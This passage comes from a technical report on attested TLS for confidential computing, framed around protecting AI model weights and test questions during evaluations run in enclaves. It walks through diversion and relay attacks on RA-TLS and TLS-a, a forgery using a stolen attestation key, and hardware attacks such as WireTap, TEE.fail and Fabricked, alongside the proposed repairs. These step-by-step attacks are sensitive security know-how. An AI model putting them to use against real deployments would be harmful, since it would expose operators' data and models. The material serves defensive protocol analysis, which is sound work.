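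Sardar set out the system model and results in a talk in November 2025. The model has three kinds of key:

| Key | Who or what holds it | What vouches for it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key (AK) | The platform's signing component | The hardware manufacturer | A genuine platform |
| Ephemeral key (EK) | One enclave | Evidence signed with AK | An enclave with a given measurement |
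| Long-term key (LTK) | A security chip in the machine | A certificate authority | One particular machine |

Any of these keys may leak, and the attacker can exploit weak cryptographic algorithms. Each goal may fail only when the leaks or weaknesses listed for it occur. The model assumes that the hardware reports measurements correctly and that the client already knows the approved measurements and genuine attestation keys. It excludes changes to an enclave after measurement. Sardar warned that the model can reveal only some of the possible attacks because it treats the client and the verifier of the evidence as one participant.

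The goals cover attestation, TLS and the combination of the two. The results for RA-TLS are for Interoperable RA-TLS, a widely used version:

| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of evidence | Holds | Holds |
| Freshness of evidence | Fails | Holds |
| Protection of attestation and ephemeral keys | Holds | Holds |
| Protection of the key that encrypts the client's data | Holds | Holds |
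| Server authentication | Fails | Fails |
| Evidence tied to the connection's secrets | Fails | Fails |
| Agreement on all attestation and TLS parameters | Fails | Fails |

The server-authentication row combines two properties, one about the server's identity and one about the TLS parameters. Both protocols fail both properties. The row on the connection's secrets concerns relay attacks.

### The diversion attack

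Suppose a developer has agreed to an evaluation at eval.example, which runs on machine A in a neutral company's data centre. A rival has a copy of the evaluation code and owns machine B, which has the same kind of processor. The parties use TLS-a in its attestation-only mode.

1. The rival loads the approved code on machine B. The enclave creates its own ephemeral key, and its measurement is the same as on machine A.
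2. The developer connects to eval.example and sends a nonce. The rival redirects the connection to machine B.
3. Machine B's hardware signs evidence containing the nonce, the measurement and a hash of the enclave's key. The enclave sends this as its certificate.
4. The enclave signs the handshake with its ephemeral key.
5. The developer checks both signatures, the nonce and the measurement, and finds them all correct.
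6. The developer sends its weights to machine B.

In the earlier notation, Supply for machine A requires Ready(A, m, k), but the trace contains only Ready(B, m, k). The rival produced this trace without forging a signature or stealing a key.

The rival still cannot decrypt the connection, so the goal of protecting the client's data key holds. The weights are in a genuine enclave running approved code, but the rival has physical control of the machine and can attack its memory for as long as the enclave runs. The developer had relied on the neutral company's building and staff to prevent that.

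With ordinary TLS, step 4 would have failed because machine B has no certificate for eval.example. RA-TLS and the attestation-only mode of TLS-a use evidence instead of that certificate. The evidence identifies the code and the kind of platform, but not the platform's owner or hostname. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) points out that the measurement does not include the hostname, so two data centres running the same program look identical. Sardar (2025) noted in another talk that a diversion can also happen between machines in one data centre.

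A second version of the attack needs one stolen attestation key, from any machine whose certificate is still valid. The attacker diverts the connection to its own program and uses the key to sign evidence containing the approved measurement. The program then receives the weights in plaintext. Sardar, who reported both attacks to the IETF's TLS group in February 2025, observed that a hostile cloud company would have no incentive to report a compromised machine so that others could revoke its key.

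### Signing with both keys

Sardar recommended combining attestation with ordinary authentication. A certificate authority would vouch for the machine's name and long-term key, and the hardware would vouch for the measurement and ephemeral key. The server would have to prove that it holds both keys, but TLS's CertificateVerify message can prove possession of only one and has no room for extensions. One of the proposed repairs sends the message twice:

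```
Certificate          = certificate for pubLTK, with evidence attached
CertificateVerify 1  = sign(privLTK, transcript up to Certificate)
CertificateVerify 2  = sign(privEK, transcript up to CertificateVerify 1)
```

In the diversion above, machine B can produce the second signature but not the first, because machine A's long-term key is in A's security chip. The second signature covers a transcript that includes the first, which ties both keys to the same handshake.

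Sardar compared five repairs. All of them keep the evidence fresh and protect the keys:

| Repair | Server authentication | Agreement on all parameters | Evidence tied to the connection's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified CertificateVerify | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Two CertificateVerify messages | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| New signature algorithm | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Separate Attestation message | Holds | Holds | Fails |
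| Modified CertificateVerify and a binder | Holds | Holds | Holds for two of three secrets |

If diversion is the only concern, the choice among the five is mostly an engineering decision. The binder, a value in the evidence derived from the connection's secrets, affects relay attacks.

The repairs should also help against an attestation key stolen from another machine, since the attacker would also need the intended machine's long-term key. The table may not show this benefit, because the server-authentication goals make an exception for leaked attestation keys.

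The repairs depend on the long-term key staying with its machine. A host that operates both A and B might let the enclave on B use A's security chip, and the developer would then see A's valid certificate while connected to B. Sardar's February report left open who should issue a virtual machine's long-term identity, why anyone should trust that issuer, and how to get a certified key into the enclave. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator could watch the machine's key being created and certify it jointly, but they would still have to prevent the host from moving the chip or letting another machine use it.

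Post-handshake attestation avoids the problem with CertificateVerify. In the version that Sardar presented in July 2025, the server completes a standard handshake with its long-term key. The client then sends a request containing a value unique within the connection. The server returns evidence based on that value and on secret material exported from the connection. The evidence is attached to the server's ordinary certificate and signed with the long-term key. Sardar had thought an earlier draft of this approach was vulnerable to both diversion attacks, and the formal analysis was still under way in November 2025.

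In 2024 Sardar favoured intra-handshake attestation because it combined security with low latency, but by November 2025 Sardar considered both pre- and intra-handshake designs unsuitable for standardization.

### When the operator's identity does not matter

The failures in the table apply to only part of the TLS-a draft. The version that Sardar analysed (Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues, 2024) already included the mode with an ordinary certificate. Sardar based the model on the draft's cloud computing example, where evidence alone authenticates the server.

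One of the users in that example supplies a proprietary machine-learning model. Tschofenig and colleagues give the users two goals: to identify the program they are dealing with and to confirm that it runs in a genuine enclave with the expected features. An enclave on the rival's machine B meets both goals.

These goals rest on a reasonable argument. Confidential computing treats the operator as untrusted, and if the hardware protected an enclave from every operator, it would not matter which one had the machine. The argument is weaker when one operator has the skill and motive to attack the hardware and another does not. Sardar adds that public-cloud customers still trust the provider for availability and for accurate information about a machine's identity and location. They may also depend on firmware that outsiders cannot inspect and rebuild, which in Sardar's comparison was true of Microsoft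 and Google but not of Amazon. A customer who trusts a provider for any of this needs to know which provider it has reached.

The operator matters much less if the evaluation uses published weights and public questions. No secrets can leak, and a genuine enclave anywhere can produce the score. The second attack would still be a danger, because someone with a stolen attestation key could fabricate the result. Sardar limited the finding to confidential computing and left open whether it applies to other settings, such as small connected devices.

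Two months after Sardar's report, the draft's editors, Tschofenig and colleagues, conceded much of the point. They added a warning that attestation alone is vulnerable to identity spoofing, especially when attackers know of an unpatched flaw in a class of hardware. They recommended the combined mode for regular applications and kept the attestation-only mode for special cases, such as setting up a machine's TLS software for the first time, where they advised extra controls. In their combined mode, the certified key is inside the enclave and the attestation evidence covers it, so one signature is enough. This makes Sardar's question about how a certified key gets into the enclave more important.

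Eric Rescorla, who edits the TLS standard, raised a different concern in a July 2025 exchange with Usama Sardar. He wanted the draft to explain more clearly what a client may conclude from the evidence. A server program that exposes its traffic keys offers much less protection than one that keeps them private, and a client that receives only a measurement needs a way to tell which kind it has reached.

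Other objections concerned where the IETF should settle the matter. In January 2026 Sardar proposed text on attestation for the architecture document of another working group, WIMSE. Yaron Sheffer, one of the TLS-a draft's editors, replied that the SEAT group was still discussing the question (quoted in Sardar, 2026, *Follow-up of meeting 122 presentation*). Kathleen Moriarty, another participant, told Sardar that hundreds of IETF protocols use TLS and that it made no sense to get stuck on attestation each time. Neither disputed the diversion attack in these replies.

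The SEAT group's draft requirements now follow Sardar's recommendation. In the IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), attestation complements endpoint authentication rather than replacing it. Tschofenig and colleagues withdrew TLS-a in July 2026. Its successor, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), defines a separate handshake message for attestation, much like the fourth repair in the table.

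## Relay attacks and the dispute over where attestation belongs in TLS

Sending an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence stops the diversion attack, provided the certificate's key stays on its machine. It does not rule out a relay attack, in which the attacker uses its own connection to present an enclave's genuine evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif to test whether attestation during the handshake can prevent this. They started from a model of TLS-a with the diversion attacks already repaired, and still found relay attacks. Their paper appeared at the ESORICS security conference in September 2026, while IETF participants were debating whether evidence should arrive during or after the handshake.

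### Seven binders and three levels

The seven candidates for the binder, which ties evidence to a connection, combine four ingredients:

- the client's TLS nonce, which is the random number in every ClientHello
- an attestation nonce, which the client sends separately for this purpose
- the early exporter, a value that both ends compute from the ClientHello
- the public half of the server's ephemeral key

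The security goal is a correlation property. If the client accepts evidence ev on a connection with secret s, and the enclave produced ev on a connection with secret s', the two secrets must be the same:

```
ClientSecret(ev, s)  ∧  ServerSecret(ev, s')  ⇒  s = s'
```

A relay violates this because the client and the enclave are on separate connections, each with the attacker at the other end. The researchers tested the property for three secrets, which they call binding levels:

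| Level | Secret | Messages it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy | The two key shares |
| 2 | Client handshake secret | All of ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client application secret | ClientHello through the server's Finished |

Each level implies the ones before it. Level 3 matters most to a developer, because keys derived from the application secret encrypt the weights.

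*Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and lists the systems that use each binder. Contrast is Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in enclaves, Private Processing is Meta's system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Cocos AI is a platform for joint computation on several parties' data. The Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC), an industry body, had adopted a proof of concept.

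| Binder | Used in | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | None listed | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Public key | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, CCC proof of concept, Meta's updated specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
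| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | TLS-a, version 06 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' proposal | None listed | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Earlier lists match binders to systems differently. In April 2026, Sardar listed Meta as using the TLS nonce alone and TLS-a as using the attestation nonce and early exporter. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a September draft, moved both systems to the rows shown here. The moves do not change which levels either system reaches, but Meta's move changes what an attacker needs, because a relay against the TLS nonce alone requires no stolen ephemeral key.

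The early exporter probably reaches level 1 because the server encrypts its evidence. An attacker who forwards the ClientHello unchanged does not know g^xy, so it cannot read the evidence. If the attacker substitutes its own key share, it can read the evidence, but the exporter value in it does not match the client's.

No binder reaches level 3 because of the order of the messages. The application secret depends on the server's Finished, which the server computes over a transcript that already contains the evidence, so evidence that included the application secret would have to contain a value derived from itself. The server could send its evidence after Finished, but Sardar and colleagues point out that the SEAT group's charter forbids changing TLS to add such a message to the handshake.

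### A relay against evidence with only a nonce

Suppose the evidence contains the client's nonce and the measurement, and the developer relies on it alone to authenticate the server.

1. The developer sends a ClientHello with nonce n, and the attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens its own connection to the genuine enclave, using n as its nonce.
3. The enclave returns evidence containing n and the approved measurement. The attacker can decrypt it because it is the client on this connection.
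4. The attacker answers the developer with this evidence and signs the handshake with a key pair it has just created.
5. The developer finds the right nonce and measurement, and sends its weights to the attacker.
6. The attacker passes the weights on to the enclave. The evaluation runs normally, and the developer sees nothing wrong.

In the earlier notation, the developer's Supply event contains the attacker's key k, but no Ready event does. If the developer also required an ordinary certificate, the attacker would need the certificate's private key.

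### A relay with a leaked ephemeral key

Adding the enclave's public key to the evidence stops the first relay. The evidence then ties the key to the enclave, and the handshake signature ties the connection to the key. This works only while nobody outside the enclave has the private key.

1. The attacker obtains the enclave's ephemeral private key.
2. The developer connects and sends an attestation nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to the enclave over a connection of its own.
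3. The enclave returns evidence containing the nonce, the measurement and its public key.
4. The attacker sends the developer this evidence with its own key share g^z, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. All the developer's checks succeed. The connection's secret is g^xz, which the attacker knows.

### How the key could leak

The danger of the second relay depends on how the attacker gets the key, and sources disagree about this. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a third-party summary, says that extracting the key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. Sardar and colleagues say that early attestation fails even without physical access to the desired machine. Both claims can be true, because an attacker could run the approved code on its own machine and extract a key there.

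Keys can also be exposed without an attack on memory. Sardar and colleagues mention keys that someone outside the enclave installs at runtime, and bugs in the enclave's code. Their November draft adds weak or repeated random numbers, which can occur, for example, after a host restores an old copy of a virtual machine. It cites a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although nobody has shown that this flaw exposed a key in attested TLS.

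These routes differ in what else the attacker gains, and so in how much a better binder would help:

| How the attacker gets the key | What else it probably gets | Would a binder with the connection's secrets help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the memory of the enclave running the evaluation | The weights and the questions | Only for later connections |
| Reads the memory of its own copy of the enclave | The secrets of any connection diverted there | No, but checking the machine's identity would |
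| Predicts the enclave's random numbers | Diffie-Hellman secrets from the same source | No |
| Knows a key installed from outside, or exploits a bug that exposes only the key | Perhaps nothing | Yes |

In the first case, the relay adds little at the time of the theft because the secrets are already lost. It becomes useful later if the enclave keeps the same key, since an attacker who had access for an hour could intercept a model sent the next month. In the last case, the finding exposes a weakness that remains even if the enclave is otherwise intact.

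The simplest precaution for an evaluation is to have the enclave generate its own key for each run and erase it afterwards. Attestation evidence alone cannot confirm that the enclave does this. As Sardar and colleagues note, AMD's firmware signs whatever value the guest supplies without checking how the guest made the key or who else has it. The parties have to read the approved code to establish how the key is handled.

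### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' responses

The researchers first reported the problem in October 2025 to a vendor, which acknowledged it that December. In a post on its design's limitations, Cocos AI described the finding that its attested TLS and the other current handshake designs were vulnerable to relays. The public vulnerability record appeared on March 26, 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, it covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. The record describes the leaked-key relay, for which the attacker must first extract the ephemeral key.

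By late November, Sardar and colleagues listed these responses:

| System or specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attests after the handshake since version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys's TLS libraries for Go and Rust | Privasys archived the handshake code in September and moved to post-handshake attestation |
| CCC proof of concept | Declared vulnerable on July 17 and archived on July 22 |
| TLS-a | Authors withdrew it on July 23 |
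| Contrast | Listed as still vulnerable, with an optional workaround since version 1.16.0 |
| Meta's Private Processing | Listed as still vulnerable |
| Early-attestation draft, TLS-a's successor | Listed as still vulnerable at version 09 |

The Contrast workaround lets clients check hardware identifiers, which helps against evidence from an attacker's own machine. The researchers object that users have to trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right identifiers. The parties to an evaluation could avoid this by recording the agreed machine's identifier themselves. A professional security firm had reviewed Meta's system, which is also on the list, but had not used formal methods.

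This list gives one side of the dispute. The document is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and it recommends that developers urgently abandon handshake attestation. It attributes TLS-a's withdrawal to the vulnerabilities, but four of TLS-a's seven authors later wrote the early-attestation draft, so they evidently did not give up the approach. It also counts dozens of security advisories against systems that attest early. Many of those concern other parts of the software, such as parsing and key storage, and would need fixing no matter where in the protocol the evidence was sent.

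The central result is better supported than the rhetoric around it. The ESORICS reviewers accepted the paper, the ProVerif models are public, and the researchers say that several IETF participants reproduced the findings, some using their own models.

### The case for attesting during the handshake

Supporters of early attestation have a good argument about timing. If evidence arrives during the handshake, the client can reject the server before the connection opens, so an application cannot accidentally send data to an unchecked endpoint. With post-handshake attestation, the application has to hold back its data until the evidence arrives. If a developer's software does not wait, it could send the developer's model weights to an unidentified program.

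Unlike the design that Sardar and colleagues first attacked, the early-attestation draft has a new binder and an optional second round of attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues reply that the new binder is still not derived directly from a shared secret. They report a symbolic proof and a pen-and-paper cryptographic proof that the first round is insecure. They accept that the second round may prevent relays, but say they then see no reason to keep the first and know of no security property that the combination adds.

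A third argument concerns the threat model. In the designs that include the server's key, the relay needs a private key that the enclave is supposed to protect. A supporter can fairly argue that an attacker who can take that key has usually defeated the enclave already. The first three rows of the table of leaks support this, but the fourth does not.

The level 3 result is also weaker than it may sound, because the correlation formula can fail even when the attacker cannot read anything. If a binder guarantees that the client and the enclave share g^xy, and the attacker cannot compute g^xy, the attacker cannot derive the application keys. The researchers say that the published vulnerabilities do not depend on weak cryptography, but those are attacks on particular products and do not show that every design below level 3 would expose the developer's weights.

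Early attestation also raises objections unrelated to relays. Sardar and colleagues warn that any client can obtain details of the server's hardware and firmware before the server has identified the client. Evidence at that stage typically covers only what the machine loaded at boot, and waiting for the hardware to sign it can slow a handshake or make it time out. A long evaluation also needs new evidence partway through, so the parties would have to implement post-handshake attestation even if they had attested earlier.

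### Attestation through exported authenticators

The competing draft, known as expat, builds on exported authenticators. This existing IETF mechanism lets one end of an open TLS connection prove that it holds another certificate. In outline, the exchange after the handshake runs:

```
request           = value c, unique within the connection
binder            = Export(connection secret, c)
evidence          = sign(privAK, <binder, m>)
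Certificate       = certificate for pubLTK, with evidence attached
CertificateVerify = sign(privLTK, <exported context, request, Certificate>)
Finished          = MAC(exported key, all of the above)
```

Export derives a new value from the connection's secrets. Like the application secret, those secrets depend on the handshake up to and including the server's Finished message, so the circularity that blocks level 3 during the handshake disappears.

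In the leaked-key relay, the attacker has one connection to the developer and another to the enclave, and the two export different values. Evidence from the enclave's connection therefore fails the developer's check, even if the attacker has stolen both signing keys. This works only if the enclave's code computes the binder from its own connection. If the code accepted a binder from outside, the attacker could submit the value from the developer's connection and get it signed.

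The extra round trip hardly matters before an evaluation that runs for hours.

Formal analysis of post-handshake attestation is less advanced than that of handshake designs. In April 2026, Sardar reported no known attacks on post-handshake attestation. A July presentation to the SEAT group covered expat's binding properties. The November draft expresses a belief that expat can reach level 3, which is more cautious than its claims about its ProVerif results on early attestation.

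At the November 2026 IETF meeting in San Francisco, Sardar presented the group's attacks to two research groups, one on formal methods and one on decentralization, neither of which sets standards for TLS. In a draft published on November 26, after the meeting, Sardar and colleagues still argue against version 09 of the early-attestation draft.

### What an attacker must obtain

A design can be compared with others by the things an attacker would need to steal. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* does this for what it terms an endpoint-substitution relay: the client sends a secret to an endpoint that the attacker can read, and the attacker forwards it to the real service so that everything appears to work. There are two sufficient ways to achieve this:

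```
service identity  ∧  accepted enclave                     ⇒  relay
service identity  ∧  ordinary machine  ∧  receiving state  ⇒  relay
```

Service identity is whatever the client checks to establish who runs the server, usually possession of a certificate's private key. On the first path, the attacker has access to a live enclave that the client's policy accepts and can recover the request from it. On the second, the attacker copies the receiving state, which is the secret that the evidence attests to, and needs no enclave of its own, as in the leaked-key relay.

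| Design | Receiving state | Does the service's certificate key also provide it? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a self-signed certificate | TLS signing key | There is no separate certificate key | Until the operator renews it |
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | The same certified key | Yes | Long-term |
| Alibaba's confidential AI service | Node's negotiation key | No | Until the operator renews it |
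| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Request-decryption key | No | Until the operator renews it |
| TLS+RA, a research design | Server's Diffie-Hellman secret | No | One connection |
| TLSLatch | Server's Diffie-Hellman secret | No | One connection |

RA-TLS with a certificate authority does worst here because one stolen key lets the attacker pass both the identity check and the attestation check. The designs in the last two rows force the attacker to steal a different secret for every connection. The table does not compare how hard each theft would be. The first path also remains open in most of the designs, since an attacker who has the certificate key and can read an accepted enclave needs no copied secret.

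### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, the design that the same paper proposes, checks the evidence before any data flows and leaves the TLS messages unchanged. It adds one program inside the server's virtual machine and another on the client's computer. The binder is a hash of the server's public key share:

```
binder = Hash("server", group, g^y)
```

1. The client sends its ClientHello as usual.
2. The server answers with g^y. The program in its virtual machine sees this message leave a local connection and asks the hardware for evidence containing the binder.
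3. The client's program lets the server's handshake messages in but holds back everything the client sends next, including its Finished message and any data.
4. It compares the binder with the g^y that the client received, and checks the hardware's signature and the measurement.
5. If the checks succeed, it releases the held messages and stops intercepting the connection. Otherwise it drops them.

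The binder contains no secret, which violates Sardar and colleagues' rule that binders must contain shared secrets. The argument for this design is that only a holder of y, or of the client's x, can compute g^xy. An attacker with the stolen certificate key can forward g^y but cannot compute g^xy from it. If the attacker substitutes its own key share, the evidence no longer matches.

The proof covers an attacker who has only the certificate key and ordinary access to the service. Their chance of recovering a random secret of ℓ bits is at most 2^-ℓ, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible amount. The proof is a written one, with no ProVerif or Tamarin model. It assumes that the kernel, the TLS library and the observing program behave correctly, and that y never leaves the virtual machine. It also assumes that the attacker has no accepted enclave that would reveal the data, so it does not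 cover an attacker who has their own machine and can get into its memory.

The developers tested TLSLatch on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor. It added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a small request, depending on the client's operating system, and between 0.4% and 4.6% to a 64-megabyte transfer. Under heavy load the server handled fewer than 300 new connections a second because each one had to wait for the hardware to sign a report. An evaluation opens only a few connections, so neither the overhead nor the connection limit should matter.

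There is also a batch mode, which lets data through immediately and checks many connections together. In the tests, confirming the oldest connection in a batch took more than four seconds, which is too late for a developer who has already started sending weights.

Even in the normal mode, TLSLatch checks a connection only once. If the host moves or updates the virtual machine partway through the questions, the parties have to open a new connection to get new evidence.

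## Modelling stolen attestation keys and broken enclaves

Comparing attested TLS designs by what an attacker must steal can leave out theft of the attestation key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* assumes that nobody can forge evidence the client would accept. An attacker with a genuine attestation key can forge it, and researchers have extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers. A formal model can include this theft and show which guarantees depend on which keys.

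### Reveal rules and conditional properties

A reveal rule gives the attacker a named secret and records that it did so. Paradžik and colleagues wrote such rules for AMD's root key, the signing key that it certifies, the secret inside each chip, and the keys that guests use to exchange messages with the firmware. The rule for a message key, slightly simplified, is:

```
rule ExtractVmpck:
  [ VMPCK(firmware, guest, key) ]
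  --[ CorruptVmpck(key) ]->
  [ Out(key) ]
```

The attacker can apply this rule at any time, so a plain claim that the key stays secret would be false. The analyst instead claims that a property holds unless the attacker revealed one of certain keys earlier. In condensed form, the strictest property of AMD's attestation reports is:

```
OwnerAccepts(report, chip c, guest g)@i
  ⇒    GuestRequested(report, c, g)@j  ∧  j < i
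    ∨  Revealed(root key)  ∨  Revealed(signing key)
    ∨  Revealed(secret of chip c)
    ∨  Revealed(message key of g)  ∨  Revealed(swapping key of g)
    ∨  Revealed(message key of either migration agent)
```

Each reveal must also come before i. Tamarin found this version false because of the migration attacks described earlier, but proved the weaker version that allows for them.

The exceptions form a map of what the parties must trust:

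| Revealed secret | What the attacker can do | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's root or signing key | Certify its own key as that of a genuine chip | Reports from any chip under that key |
| Secret of the chip | Derive the chip's attestation key and sign false reports | Reports from that chip |
| Guest's message key | Ask the firmware for a genuine report containing the attacker's data | Reports on that guest |
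| Guest's swapping key | Read the message key from swapped-out memory | Reports on that guest |
| Migration agent's message key | Read the keys of guests as they migrate | Reports on guests that the agent manages |

The secrets of other chips are not on the list, so a key stolen from chip B should not help an attacker forge a report that names chip A. A client that accepts any genuine AMD chip loses this protection, because the exception then covers every chip whose certificate is still valid.

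An analyst can test an exception by deleting it and running the tool again. If the tool finds an attack, the guarantee depends on that secret. Models of other protocols have their own reveal rules, such as those for the enclave's ephemeral key in attested TLS and for session keys in SPDM.

The map covers only failures that the model has a rule for. In the SEV-SNP model, the firmware always reports the true measurement of the guest it launched, so the map leaves out attacks that make genuine firmware sign a false measurement. Such an attack would break the property without revealing any key.

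### Attacks on real hardware

Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of failure:

| Attack | Platform | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Brief physical access, under €50 | Protected data, and on SGX also attestation keys | Out of scope |
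| TEE.fail on Intel | SGX and TDX with DDR5 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | The key that certifies attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail on AMD | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Signing keys of a program inside a guest | Out of scope |
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Tampered memory modules | False measurements in genuine reports | Fixed in software |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Guest memory, and false measurements in genuine reports | Firmware update |

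WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the deterministic memory encryption in current server processors, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Intel's older SGX design for consumer chips avoided this, but according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel changed the encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

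SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's equipment consists of readily available second-hand electronics. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The WireTap researchers used forged evidence to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them its secret seed. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

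In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's key from the provisioning certification enclave and used it on real hardware to carry out the TDX forgery described earlier. The attack did less damage on AMD because AMD's attestation key is inside the security processor, whereas Intel's is in an enclave that uses ordinary memory. The keys taken from the AMD guest could still matter in an evaluation, since an enclave's ephemeral TLS key is also in guest memory.

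Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against physical attackers, and it does not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It says an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD also rules out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). These positions are consistent with what the companies had promised, but a party whose rival owns the machine needs protection against these attacks.

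Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) describe *FABRICKED*, an attack that needs no physical access. They changed the untrusted motherboard firmware so that the security processor failed to set up the table protecting guest memory. They could then replace a malicious guest's measurement with an approved one, and the genuine processor signed it every time. They could also switch on debugging in a guest that had already passed attestation, which let them read and change its memory. This took 1.6 milliseconds on average, and the guest could not detect it.

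AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10 and lists firmware mitigations. The rating counts only damage to integrity, even though Schlüter and colleagues could read the guest's memory.

Severity scores are a poor guide to these attacks because vendors exclude physical attacks, which leaves WireTap and TEE.fail without scores. Sardar and colleagues use severity scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, since their relay flaw there scored higher than Fabricked.

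### What a host can do with one attestation key

Suppose the developer is the host and has taken an attestation key from one of its own machines. The evaluator accepts evidence from any genuine platform of that type.

1. The host starts an ordinary program outside any enclave and creates a key pair for it.
2. The evaluator sends a nonce. The host writes evidence containing the nonce, the approved measurement and a hash of the program's public key, and signs it with the stolen key.
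3. The evaluator finds a valid certificate chain and the right values, and sends its questions.
4. The program gives the questions to the host.
5. The host chooses a score, and the program returns it with whatever signatures the protocol requires.

The trace contains the evaluator's Approve, Supply and Accept events, but no Ready or Ran event, because no enclave ever existed. The consequences for the evaluator's goals are:

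| Goal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions go only to an approved enclave | Fails | No enclave created the key |
| Agreement on program, inputs and result | Fails | No enclave computed the score |
| Computation follows approval | Fails | There was no computation |
| Secrecy of the questions | Fails | The host can read them |
| At most one accepted score per run | Holds | The evaluator can enforce this from its own records |

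Binding the evidence to the TLS connection does not help, because the fake enclave is the endpoint of that connection and can compute the correct binder. A certificate for the machine does not help either if the host can use the security chip that holds the certificate's key.

With the commitments, the evaluator can still prove which questions it sent and the developer is still bound to one model, but nothing connects the score to that model. If an independent host carried out the attack, it would get both parties' secrets and could send each a different score. If the evaluator were the host, it would get the weights. This may be the worst outcome, because the developer cannot take back a copied model, whereas the evaluator can replace leaked questions.

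A host that steals an attestation key cannot use it to recover secrets from earlier runs in genuine enclaves, because the key is used only to sign evidence, not to decrypt data. Old scores may become unreliable, however, because a signature does not show when it was made, so the host could sign a backdated result. The parties can guard against this by recording every score in a log that the host cannot alter.

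### Enclaves that leak but compute correctly

A stolen attestation key destroys both secrecy and trust in the score. Some weaker attacks only let the host see what the enclave is doing. Tramèr and colleagues call an enclave "transparent" if the host can see everything inside it but can't change the computation or forge evidence. A symbolic model would represent this with a reveal rule that gives the attacker the weights, the questions and the enclave's private keys, but not the attestation key.

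Secrecy fails under this assumption, but agreement on the score can survive. The enclave cannot authenticate the score with its ephemeral key, because the host has seen that key. The hardware therefore has to sign the score, together with the run's label r and its terms d:

```
evidence = sign(ak, <m, hash(r, d, v)>)
```

A host that knew the connection's keys could substitute easier questions. But d includes the evaluator's commitment, so the evaluator would reject the evidence for containing the wrong commitment.

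A transparent enclave is enough for a useful evaluation when the developer is the host. The weights leak only to their owner, and the evaluator can treat its questions as used up after one run. The evaluator must withhold the questions until it has the developer's commitment to a model, or the developer could adjust the model to suit them. The goals stated earlier do not require this order, so the analyst has to add it. If the evaluator is the host, a transparent enclave cannot protect the weights.

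Current processors may not meet the assumption if the host can read all of memory. On AMD, a host that found the guest's message key in memory could request a genuine report on any score it chose. On Intel, TEE.fail extracted the key that certifies attestation keys. Battering RAM and Fabricked also let the attacker change protected memory, so the computation itself may be wrong. The transparent model suits narrower leaks, such as a timing side channel that exposes the questions but no keys.

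### Revocation

If a vendor revokes a stolen key's certificate, clients that check the revocation list will reject evidence signed with the key. This works only after someone reports the theft, and a rival host has no reason to report it. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", so the evaluator would have seen no warning in the machine's status.

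Revocation is more useful against flaws that a vendor can fix. After a fix for Fabricked, for example, the parties can reject evidence from older firmware. The interposer attacks have no equivalent fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption.

### Listing particular machines

The parties can also decide in advance which machines they will accept, using the identifiers in AMD's reports and Intel's certificates. A key stolen from any other machine is then useless, so the formal property needs an exception only for secrets stolen from the listed chips, rather than from any chip of that type.

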